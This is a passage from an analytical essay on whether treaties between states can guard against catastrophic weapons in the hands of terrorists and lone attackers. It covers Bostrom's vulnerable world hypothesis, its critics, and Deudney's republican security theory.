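# Can agreements between states protect against catastrophic weapons in the hands of small groups?

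## Why treaties between states do not bind terrorists, cults or lone attackers

In arms control, states limit their own weapons on condition that other states limit theirs. The United States and the Soviet Union used it during the Cold War to cap their nuclear missiles. In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, governments went further and renounced a whole class of weapon. Only governments are parties to these agreements, which leaves out terrorist cells, cults and lone attackers. This gap did little harm for most of the twentieth century, because only governments could afford weapons that kill hundreds of thousands of people. Scholars and officials now disagree about how dangerous the gap has become, and about whether governments could close it without surveilling their entire populations.

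Mutual restraint here means an arrangement in which states limit their own dangerous capabilities on condition that others do the same, with some way to check compliance. A small actor is an individual or group that is not a state and controls no territory. This excludes armed movements that govern land, such as the Taliban, because an enemy can blockade, bomb or bargain with them much as it would with a state. Catastrophic capability is the practical ability to cause deaths or damage on a scale that only states could once cause. Somebody who has read how to grow a pathogen but cannot obtain it, keep it alive or spread it does not have this capability.

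### How states hold one another back

Suppose two rival states each own a thousand missiles and agree to keep five hundred. Each destroys half its stock, then checks the other using satellites and inspectors who visit bases and count missiles. If one finds that the other has hidden a hundred missiles, it can protest, leave the treaty and rebuild. With no court or police force to enforce it, the treaty holds, when it does, because each side wants the other's restraint to continue and knows that cheating would end it.

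Arms control treaties between states achieved a great deal. Daniel Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* lists bans on nuclear tests and on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed, followed by American–Soviet treaties that brought substantial reductions as the Cold War ended. One weakness of such treaties is that any party may leave, and Deudney notes that the United States later withdrew from several landmark ones.

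Beneath the treaties lies deterrence, the threat of a blow in return. Its logic fits in one line. An attacker holds back when

p × C > G

where p is the chance that the victim finds out who struck and can strike back, C is the loss the attacker would then suffer, and G is what the attacker hopes to gain. For a state that faces nuclear-armed enemies, p is close to one, because radar and satellites show where a missile came from, and C includes its cities, its army and its rulers' own lives.

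In "Liberty and Armageddon", the sixth chapter of *The Lesser Evil* (2004), based on his 2003 Gifford Lectures, the Canadian historian Michael Ignatieff argues that international order since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 has rested on each state's monopoly of legitimate force within its own territory. Rulers could assume that a credible threat would deter other rulers from aggression. That assumption depended, more than most people noticed, on weapons being so expensive to make and so hard to store that only states could keep them. Once such weapons become small and cheap, states lose their monopoly, and a few people could attack a country in ways that only another country could before.

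Ignatieff admitted that he had no direct evidence that terrorists had acquired such weapons, though he thought it reasonable to expect that they would. More than twenty years later, no terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb, so his forecast was at least premature. His explanation of why deterrence would fail against terrorists who had such weapons does not depend on when they acquire them.

### What a small actor lacks

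Gabriella Blum writes in *Invisible Threats* that governments can generally monitor, deter and bargain with countries, but that individuals and small groups are much harder to police, especially across the world.

In a treaty, each state offers restraint in exchange for restraint, but a cult that offered to give up its anthrax would be confessing to a crime. Some armed groups obey the laws of war because they hope for recognition, but others do not want what a treaty can give. Ignatieff thought that Al Qaeda wanted to punish the United States and its allies and had no interest in governing, which left nothing to negotiate about. *Innovation's Darker Future* (Wittes, 2010) explains that the Biological Weapons Convention dealt almost entirely with official programmes because in 1972 it was still science fiction to imagine anyone but a state making a serious biological weapon. In the United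 States, the convention's restrictions did not reach private individuals until Congress passed a criminal statute in 1989.

Inspectors need a site to inspect, such as a uranium enrichment plant. A small group or lone attacker declares no site, and in biology may not need an unusual one, because the equipment for making a weapon is generally the same as that used in ordinary life science. Wittes opens with an invented graduate student who rebuilds smallpox at a university where such work attracts no suspicion. He concedes that real students faced technical obstacles, though he expected these to shrink. Private companies now drive much of the change in the field, and *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, concludes that looking only to states, conventions and treaties "will only get you so far".

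It can also be hard to know whom to punish. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax powder from a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, killing five people and injuring 17. Investigators took seven years to build a case against one man, Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence and killed himself before any trial, and Wittes notes that doubts about the case persist. In Oregon in 1984 members of the Rajneesh cult spread salmonella, and investigators took a year to realise that the outbreak was an attack. A country that cannot tell whether a hostile state, a political group or one angry person attacked it does not know whom to retaliate against. Still, investigators did name suspects in both cases, so an attacker who hopes to live a long life has some reason to fear being caught, even years later.

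Many attackers do not hope for that, so Ignatieff sorted terrorists by what they have to lose. Groups that fight to free a particular people have a lot to lose, because reprisals fall on that people. He judged Palestinian bombers unlikely to set off a weapon of mass destruction because it would kill many Palestinians and Israel's response would kill more. Loners have no such community to protect, but some want fame and must survive to enjoy it. Ignatieff expected them to prefer the publicity of an apocalyptic threat to annihilation. Such a threat would take enormous police effort to handle but would not destroy a city. He most feared the loner who cares neither for fame nor for life. He thought Al Qaeda and cults such as Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, were equally impossible to deter. The likelihood that Afghans would suffer for the attacks of 11 September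 had no evident effect on the men who trained in Afghanistan. For people like these, C is close to zero, and even certain identification (p equal to one) would not hold them back.

Deterring individuals is also harder because it has to work on all eight billion people rather than on some 190 governments. If one person in ten million were willing to use a catastrophic weapon, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be eight hundred such people.

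Governments can try to deter the states that host terrorists. Terrorists need shelter, money and weapons, and a state that supplies these risks losing its cities and rulers. Ignatieff cited Libya as a case where pressure worked, since it sponsored terrorism until international sanctions and isolation changed its course. But he estimated that 10 to 15 states lacked the capacity to deny sanctuary to terrorists even if they wished to, so threats alone would not make them do it. Deterring host states also does not stop attackers who live in the country they attack, as the main suspect in the anthrax case did.

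*Does Nuclear Deterrence Apply in the Age of Terrorism* (2009), an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, suggests that people who cannot be deterred may not last long enough to matter much, because suicidal cults cannot readily turn themselves into lasting institutions and soon fade away. It still calls ignoring terrorists with nuclear weapons irresponsible. How reassuring this is depends on how long a catastrophic weapon takes to make. A group that falls apart after three years will not finish a project that needs ten, but it might finish one that needs six months.

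### From terrorists to anyone at all

Ignatieff was thinking mainly of terrorists who buy or steal weapons that states have made. Wittes, a legal analyst at the Brookings Institution in Washington, and Blum, a law professor at Harvard, also considered people who make weapons themselves, and technologies in everyday use such as networked computers, drones and gene synthesis. In *The Future of Violence* (2015), they ask, "How do you govern a world in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere?"

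Wittes and Blum were thinking of the foundations of the liberal state. Enlightenment thinkers justified government as a trade, in which people give up some of their liberty to a power that can protect them and so make the rest worth having. If individuals can do harm that no government is able to prevent, citizens have given up liberty without getting that protection. Wittes had already warned in 2010 that governments would respond dramatically, and that their options looked "intrusive, oppressive, and unlikely to do much good". Blum, in her own essay, foresaw a harsh trade-off in which the state gains surveillance powers and people lose privacy and liberty as they have understood them.

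Their tone had shifted by the time of the joint book. According to Harvard Law School's *Power and Peril to the People*, they reject the idea that people must give up liberty for security, and point out that the least free countries are not the most secure. But they want more surveillance, as long as it comes with checks and balances. Blum said she was comfortable with surveillance "within bounds" if it protected her from "lots of Little Brothers", meaning private people far less accountable than a democratic government.

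Neither of them could fully explain why chemical and biological attacks had been so rare. Blum called it a happy conundrum for which she had no good answer, while Wittes attributed it to would-be attackers' lack of imagination and technical skill. If Wittes was right about skill, anything that makes it easier to acquire matters a great deal, which is why artificial intelligence has entered the argument. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) printed extracts. Amodei names biology as the area that worries him most, and describes the typical individual attacker as disturbed, unpredictable and unskilled. He writes that unskilled attackers might have the most to gain from AI that makes killing many people much easier.

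### Guarding things and watching people

A government that wants to stop such a person can watch the things he needs, or it can watch him.

Material control means guarding, licensing or tracking the things an attack needs, such as fissile material, synthetic DNA or AI chips. A quarry, for example, needs a licence to buy explosives, keeps them in a locked store and records how much it uses. The police can check the store against the records without learning anything about people who have no business with explosives. Surveillance of persons means collecting information on what people say, do or plan, for example by opening everybody's letters to look for bomb plots. It is mass surveillance when a government does this to whole populations without prior suspicion of anyone. The police would miss a bomb made from farm fertiliser if they only inspected quarries, and a bomber who writes to nobody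 if they only opened letters.

Larry Wayne Harris, a member of the Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria from a private company on the stationery of a laboratory that did not exist. Only after the company had shipped the cultures to his home did an employee become concerned and contact the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency. The authorities then obtained a search warrant and found pathogens and explosives. In 2002 Congress tightened the rules, so that anyone who wants to handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must register and undergo a security risk assessment. These checks cover only people who ask for the material.

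How much material controls can do depends on where the weapon comes from. Ignatieff saw three ways for a weapon to pass from a state to terrorists: a government gives or sells it to them, thieves steal it, or a scientist smuggles out the technology or secrets behind it. All three start in a country's arsenals and laboratories, and other states can use treaties to press that country to secure them. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern well because the American government restricted both the materials and the knowledge from the beginning. Biotechnology was developed openly, for medicine and farming. Wittes stresses that its materials, unlike highly enriched uranium, are neither scarce nor expensive, and the student in his hypothetical steals nothing from a government.

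The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason to think that states must watch their own citizens closely as well as restrain one another. It holds that at some level of technology civilization is very likely to be devastated unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. On that view, governments would have to police everyone. Those who share the fear of an all-powerful state in Deudney's republican security theory have reason to look first at controlling materials and getting states to hold one another to those controls. Governments could also build defences, such as vaccines and good public health services, so that an attack which gets through kills fewer people, or they could accept some risk. According to *Overblown*, a book review in The New Republic, the political scientist John Mueller argues that a country can readily absorb the damage of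 even a significant terrorist attack, with hundreds or thousands of deaths, so long as it does not overreact.

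## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with good. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he does not think people have been particularly careful about what they invent.

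Bostrom illustrates the danger with an invented history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. In Bostrom's version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery and a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret, because he would have had to tell other physicists the reason to persuade them to stop publishing. If the American government had closed the physics departments, some of the expelled students would have worked out why, and scientists abroad would have found the method independently. Police could confiscate glass and batteries, but glass fragments would remain for years, and nihilists, extortionists and curious people would destroy many cities. The survivors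 would live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids and networks of paid informants. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, society breaks into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

### What the hypothesis states

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a gravely illegal act virtually impossible. No mechanism reliably brings states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments have a wide range of motives, with plenty of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls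 the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves.

Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation below extinction. An event counts if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts more than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's eight billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and the world economy had largely recovered a few years later.

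Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In Type-2a, a few powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon, for instance because whoever strikes first wins. In Type-2b, many people each do a little harm that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. Type-0 covers unforeseen accidents. Small actors matter chiefly to Type-1, so the case for preventive policing rests mainly on it. Bostrom doubts that surveillance of citizens would do much to prevent Type-2a, and suspects it could make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

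Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. If five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear device after a year's work, most cities would probably survive, though a group like Aum Shinrikyo would become much more dangerous. If the same effort could instead produce a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

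### Eight thousand people

The reasoning is easier to check as a formula. The number of attackers who succeed is roughly

R = N × f × c × (1 − s)

where N is the number of people in the world, f is the share who belong to the apocalyptic residual, c is the share of those who can use the technology, and s is the share of attackers that the police stop in time. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that nobody can deter. One in a million out of eight billion is 8,000 people. In "easy nukes" almost anyone can build the bomb, so c is close to one. Police who stop 99.9 per cent of these people still miss eight.

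If eight attempts get through on average, and attempts are independent, the chance that none gets through is about one in 3,000. For a 90 per cent chance of no attack, police would have to stop about 99.9987 per cent of attempts. Even well-run states stop nowhere near this share of ordinary crimes, and Bostrom points out that murder and rape continue everywhere.

How much eight failures matter depends on the weapon. Eight bombs that each killed a million people would cause eight million deaths, less than one per cent of the 1.2 billion in Bostrom's definition of devastation. Reaching that number would take 1,200 such bombs, so with 8,000 would-be bombers, police could keep the deaths below it by stopping just over 85 per cent of them. That could still leave a thousand cities in ruins, and the economy would collapse long before the last of them was destroyed. But eight releases of a pathogen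 that each killed 200 million people would pass the threshold, and with a pathogen that could kill everyone, a single failure would be enough. The demand for near-perfect policing therefore comes from the most destructive cases.

The other inputs are uncertain too. Bostrom offers one in a million as a plausible guess, without deriving it from crime records or surveys. The value of c may matter even more. If only one person in 10,000 could use the technology, and skill were unrelated to motive, the expected number of capable attackers would fall from 8,000 to 0.8 even without policing. Most of the current dispute about AI and biology is over how fast c is rising.

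### Why lesser measures fall short

Bostrom agrees with Ignatieff that deterrence fails against attackers who do not mind dying. Secrecy can at best delay the spread of dangerous knowledge, because other people can rediscover what one government hides. Censorship also has a poor record. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. A debate among scientists over whether to publish certain results on avian flu may have drawn more attention to them. Controls on materials work well against many threats but fail when the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries.

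Stopping all invention would prevent black balls, but Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe too. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. Researchers could, for example, avoid developing laser methods of enriching uranium, which might let people make bomb material in smaller plants with less energy. This approach helps delay a black ball but does not solve the problem if destruction always stays easier than defence.

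Governments might also try to shrink the apocalyptic residual, for example through education or better mental health care. Bostrom argues that halving it would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how deadly a black ball would be, so he treats it as about equally likely that an average person could use it to kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore also uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if that number lies between the residual's new size and its old one, a range of about 0.3 powers of ten (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). Halving therefore removes a tenth of the risk if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and a twentieth if it spans six.

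The same arithmetic applies to good but imperfect policing, though Bostrom does not pursue this. Stopping nine attackers in ten shrinks the residual by a factor of ten, which on his assumptions would remove between a sixth and a third of the risk. Stopping nine in ten of those who remain would remove the same amount again. Limited controls could therefore reduce the risk considerably even if they did not cover the worst cases.

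Bostrom wants governments to run background checks on staff in certain laboratories, track key equipment, require suppliers to verify their customers and protect whistleblowers better. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, which would replace the open sale of machines that make it. He also favours a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. Screening laboratory staff should work best in the first years after a discovery, when only specialists can use it. But he sees two weaknesses in the American checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens. Other countries have laxer rules, so a bad actor can go there instead, and the checks concentrate on samples of microbes when information and technology increasingly matter more. He warns that partial measures protect against only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a while.

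### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom thinks a general defence against Type-1 vulnerabilities would require states to monitor citizens closely enough to intercept anybody who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. In one version, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and may question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them, and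 both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of ways in which governments could use such a system.

Bostrom suggests that if the yearly cost fell to around $140 a person, the system could cover the world for less than one per cent of world output. He gives the $140 as an example, not an estimate. For eight billion people, the bill would be $1.12 trillion a year. World output is about $120 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share is a little over 0.9 per cent. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output is somewhat above $200 trillion and the share is about 0.55 per cent. Market rates suit the cameras and computers, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing-power parity suits the officers' wages. His claim holds on both measures, though narrowly on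 the first. But in a country where income per person is $1,000 a year, $140 is 14 per cent of it, so a system that covered everyone would need large transfers from rich countries.

He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes, which would save money on police, courts and prisons. This assumes that the software seldom accuses innocent people. If only one person in a million is a real plotter, even a small error rate would swamp officers with false alarms. One footnote describes a cheaper version in which only "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tag. That version depends on governments knowing in advance whom to tag, which they did not know in the 2001 anthrax case.

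Bostrom considers having states build a preventive policing system before a black ball appears and leave it mostly switched off. He argues that a reliable system would take many years to build, while the warning might last only days if, for example, a laboratory published a result and a blogger then explained how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale. The danger is that a later government could switch the system on for its own purposes, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". As a partial safeguard, he proposes designs in which several independent parties must consent before the system will run, and in which officials see only the information they need. He thinks a careful project started in calm times might even be less dangerous than one that a frightened government rushes through after an attack. He leaves the question of how likely such safeguards are to work in practice to further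 study.

It would not be enough for each state to police its own territory, because a pathogen made in one country can kill people in every country. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance strong enough to deal with states that refuse to carry it out.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be "at all confident" that it is false. He does not recommend the Panopticon all things considered, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance". He acknowledges that surveillance could help despots survive and make people afraid to say anything unusual, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason in favour of stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability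 that the hypothesis is true. Some readers have nonetheless taken him to be advocating total surveillance, which is understandable because his summary for policymakers states that civilization "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with such inventions.

### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in the technology industry were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. Hanson had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He added remarks from others who had looked, including Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on his paper. Sandberg had plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index climbs steeply up to the hydrogen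 bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

This is good evidence against the claim that the world is already becoming vulnerable in the way "easy nukes" describes, though Hanson recognises that Bostrom does not make that claim. In Szilard's imaginary world, a graph of the damage done by lone attackers would also have stayed flat until someone first used the glass and the battery to make a bomb. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives a real example of how badly experience can mislead. William Leahy, a senior American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, said, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Before people understood nuclear physics, it would have seemed absurd that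 two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city.

Nielsen thinks simple recipes for catastrophe could exist even though nature and chance have not hit on one, because deliberate search can find what they miss. Matter can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random mixing would explore almost none of them, whereas a person who understands chemistry knows which ones to try. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, thinly coated so that they do not react. Fire would be almost unknown there, yet anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set much of the surface alight.

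Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a scale, and no one has a good way to measure where on it the world lies. Past data can be evidence against a rising trend but do little to rule out an unknown invention, so the vulnerable world hypothesis is hard to support or refute. Nielsen also notes that the answer does not depend on physics alone. For example, whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can fight it, so vaccines could turn what would have been a black ball grey.

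Hanson also suspects that planning around unlikely disasters leads to bad policy, much as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". For every extreme scenario that justifies more government, there may be another that justifies less, such as a permanent world tyranny, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Bostrom mentions the possibility of such a tyranny but leaves it out of his calculation because, he says, the drawbacks of surveillance are already well known. Hanson thinks those drawbacks should be explored as imaginatively as the benefits.

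### A map of the urn, and the people surveillance would anger

The astronomer Milan Ćirković offers two additions to the framework, which he insists are not criticisms. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* he objects to treating invention as a lottery. Engineers build each technology from earlier ones in steps they can explain, so in principle researchers could map which inventions lead to which, then mark and avoid the dangerous branches. He compares this to the knowledge of a car mechanic, who cannot recite every part but knows which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. To the objection that the task is hopelessly complex, Ćirković responds with a list of things that experts wrongly declared impossible, such as flying from New York to Paris.

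Bostrom had partly anticipated this when he supposed that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours. The greater difficulty is that a good map would also help the apocalyptic residual. Nielsen worries that just naming a dangerous possibility can help bring it about, and thinks that early warnings about AI inspired some founders of the leading AI companies. Researchers could keep the map secret, but then they would face Szilard's problem of explaining to other scientists why they should stop.

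The second addition is Ćirković's proposal that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. If Ćirković is right, surveillance could start a vicious circle in which heavier policing makes more people want to destroy civilization, creating a need for still heavier policing.

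A novel is weak evidence, and even in this one Ye's chief ally is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. The attackers in the previous section do not fit well either, since Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan and Bruce Ivins worked for the American government. But the mechanism is believable, and the formula shows when it would matter. If surveillance doubled the residual from 8,000 to 16,000 but stopped 99.9 per cent of them, 16 would get through instead of eight, which is still far better than 8,000. If it doubled the residual and stopped only half, 8,000 would still get through, and everyone would have lost their privacy. Ćirković's objection therefore applies most to the mediocre surveillance that governments are likely to have for years before anything like the Panopticon works.

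### Collapse without a culprit

David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that civilization could fall even if the urn held no black balls. He suggests that useful inventions accumulate and come to depend on one another until a single shock can bring down the whole system. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ). If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system with ten parts has a nearly 10 per cent chance of failing, and one with a hundred parts has a 63 per cent chance. A family farm once needed a blacksmith and draught animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if it lost them. A modern farm may need satellites, specialised chips and remote servers, which may fail for everybody at once.

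Manheim lists three conditions for fragility to end in collapse: companies must keep choosing efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, society must not become so rich that backups cost next to nothing, and weak points must remain hard to find. Computer networks are an exception, because engineers designed them to survive foreseeable failures. Preventive policing would do nothing about a breakdown that nobody intended. Fragility also increases Type-1 risk, because it takes fewer attackers to break a fragile society. A worldwide monitoring network would also be one more complicated system on which everyone depended.

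### Doubts about the premises

Catherine Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions both the premises and the remedy. She sees no need to assume that technological development must continue unchecked. In her view, governments could bargain with groups that would use mass destruction to gain something, while groups that want it for its own sake are much rarer and, she expects, less competent. Several ways of causing terrible harm already seem feasible, yet the worst outcomes have not happened. She infers that catastrophe is harder to cause than it looks, that the people who want it are less capable than others fear, or that existing precautions work better than people think.

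These points apply to the present, when an attack still takes skill. They have less force against a true Type-1 technology, which by definition needs little competence and few willing people. Brewer's argument does challenge the idea that such a technology is likely to exist, a question Bostrom leaves open. She concludes that ubiquitous surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. She argues that even under honest and effective rulers it would discourage unusual thought, and that confidence in the system might lead people to neglect other defences.

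Other critics on the forum go further and argue for faster progress, because they believe that every dangerous invention has an antidote and that more inventors will find it sooner. But an antidote also has to be distributed, and after a single release of a pathogen in one place, a vaccine has to reach billions of people.

More recent work on AI has left the question open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that cites Bostrom, lists as an open problem how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable, and gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example of such intervention. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that preventing the killing of all humanity requires somebody to have the power to prevent it, whether one central body or many separate ones, but leaves aside the political question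 of who that should be.

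## Republican security theory: restraint without a world state

Bostrom's remedy requires a power strong enough to police every country, and people could come to fear that power as much as the attackers. The American political scientist Daniel Deudney had already built a theory around these two fears in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that people are in danger both under anarchy, when nobody can stop their neighbours from killing them, and under unchecked hierarchy, when nobody can stop their rulers from doing so. Security therefore requires avoiding both. He calls this republican security theory because he traces it through thinkers who wrote about republics, from ancient Greece to the founding of the United States. He defines a republic as an association in which the people are sovereign and power is subject to mutual limits.

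### Anarchy, hierarchy and negarchy

In an interview, Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60*, Deudney places political orders on a triangle whose corners are anarchy, hierarchy and negarchy. Scholars often use a line from anarchy to hierarchy instead, which implies that any move away from disorder is a move towards a ruler. In a negarchy, mutual restraints maintain order without a ruler. His leading example is the early United States. Instead of staying fully independent or accepting a king, the thirteen states set up a Congress, a president and courts that could block one another.

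The size of the area that needs such an order depends on what Deudney calls violence interdependence, roughly how much harm people in one place can do to people in another. He grades it as absent, weak, strong or intense. Two kingdoms armed with spears and separated by mountains can live without a common government, though they may fight wars. If each can destroy the other within an hour, they need some real government over both. Better weapons have therefore kept enlarging the area that needs governing. Industrial war made countries the size of France too small to protect their people, which left superpowers the size of continents, and nuclear missiles then made even those too small.

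After 1945 many who reasoned this way concluded that the world needed a single state. In the eighteenth century Immanuel Kant had already seen the danger that such a state could become a tyranny. Campbell Craig's *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) explains Kant's reasoning. Other countries can remove a tyrant, and his subjects can flee abroad, but a world tyranny would have no rivals and leave nowhere to flee. Kant therefore settled for a confederation of sovereign trading states.

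Deudney thinks a world union could avoid tyranny because it would have no outside enemy. Governments have used foreign threats, real and imagined, to justify heavy taxes, conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent. A union of the whole planet could not use that justification, so its founders could leave out the military machinery that makes states powerful.

A world union would remove foreign war as an excuse for repression, but it would leave terrorism, because terrorists, cults and lone attackers would live inside the union. The American government greatly expanded its surveillance in response to the 2001 attack by nineteen hijackers. A world union that faced a few such attacks could find the same reasons to watch its citizens, even with no rival states.

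### A union without an arsenal

Deudney's 2024 chapter traces changes in "nuclear one-worldism", his name for the view that nuclear weapons make the old system of separate states untenable. Almost all of its early supporters wanted a world state. They proposed many checks and balances to keep it from turning despotic, but none seemed strong enough to rely on. Later thinkers, including Deudney, preferred that governments disarm step by step without creating a central power.

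In his version, states join a confederal union with an explicit right to leave. No member may have nuclear weapons ready for use, and ideally no international body has more than a minimal capacity for violence. Each member keeps the means to rebuild its weapons at isolated, heavily fortified sites, which are alike in every country and open to the others' monitors. A state that cheated would know that its rivals could rearm too. The purpose of the design is to put the time needed for rebuilding between a decision to use nuclear weapons and the ability to use them. States would also publish the results of their weapons tests, or test only jointly.

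Realists often compare states to billiard balls that knock against one another. Deudney says nuclear weapons have made states as fragile as eggs, and that they need a structure that keeps them from colliding, as a carton does for eggs, rather than a larger state.

### Leakage as an argument for arms control

Small actors matter in the theory mainly as a reason for states to disarm. Deudney writes of nuclear capability "leaking" from states into other hands. He lists cults, revolutionary movements, coup plotters, criminal gangs, anarchists and accelerationists, who want to hasten the collapse of society, among those with plausible motives to use it. He says growing awareness of leakage since the mid-1980s has become an important part of the case for eliminating nuclear weapons.

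One more warhead makes a state safer only if the extra deterrence outweighs the extra risk that somebody steals, buys or smuggles it out. If a state already has several hundred warheads that can survive a first strike, another one adds almost no deterrence. The extra chance of losing it may also be small, but the loss would put a bomb in the hands of people who may not be deterred. A government that considers only the threat from rival states will therefore keep too many weapons.

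In the interview, Deudney says he wants to combine the arguments of several schools, including "theorists of omniviolence", who study what happens when weapons leak to non-state actors who cannot readily be deterred. He also wrote the chapter "Omniviolence, Arms Control, and Limited Government" for *The Limits of Constitutional Democracy* (2011), a collection edited by Tulis and Macedo on how constitutions cope with emergencies, war and globalisation.

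Nobody knows how large the risk of leakage is. Deudney himself says that we lack good grounds for confidently estimating how likely anyone is to use nuclear weapons. The risk of leakage gives governments a reason to hold fewer weapons, but they cannot work out from it how much each cut would improve safety.

Deudney does not think disarmament can replace policing. He argues that leakage also requires states to cooperate in counter-terrorism, policing and intelligence, and he warns that counter-terrorism has a "liberty fallout" that erodes many individual rights. The phrase echoes Russell Ayres's 1975 law review article on policing plutonium, which Deudney cites. Smaller stocks of plutonium should therefore help liberty as well as security, because governments would have fewer workers to vet and fewer thefts to investigate.

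### Parties that check nobody

Members of a negarchy restrain one another because each can block or hurt the rest. A small actor does not restrain the members in this way, and the union can offer it no more than a treaty can.

Deudney's own rule, that anarchy becomes intolerable wherever people can destroy one another, makes the difficulty worse. If a few people could one day kill millions on another continent, individuals everywhere would need to be restrained, and the theory seems to lead back to Bostrom's worldwide police.

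However, republics have always contained citizens who could kill their neighbours. They deal with such people through laws, police and courts, and they limit the police. Deudney thinks the world has become so small that a town's methods now suit it. His models include zoning rules, building codes, pollution controls and safety standards for appliances. Most of these regulate things, as material controls do.

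Three ideas in Deudney's writings could extend republican security theory to small actors. States could hold less that is worth stealing, bind one another to police their own territory, and divide power among those who do the policing.

### Smaller arsenals leave less to steal

Deudney estimates that all the world's fissile uranium and plutonium would roughly fill a high school gymnasium, and the material gives off detectable radiation. He wants a full global inventory, then an end to plutonium production and less uranium enrichment. States could burn much of the remainder in reactors or bury it deep underground.

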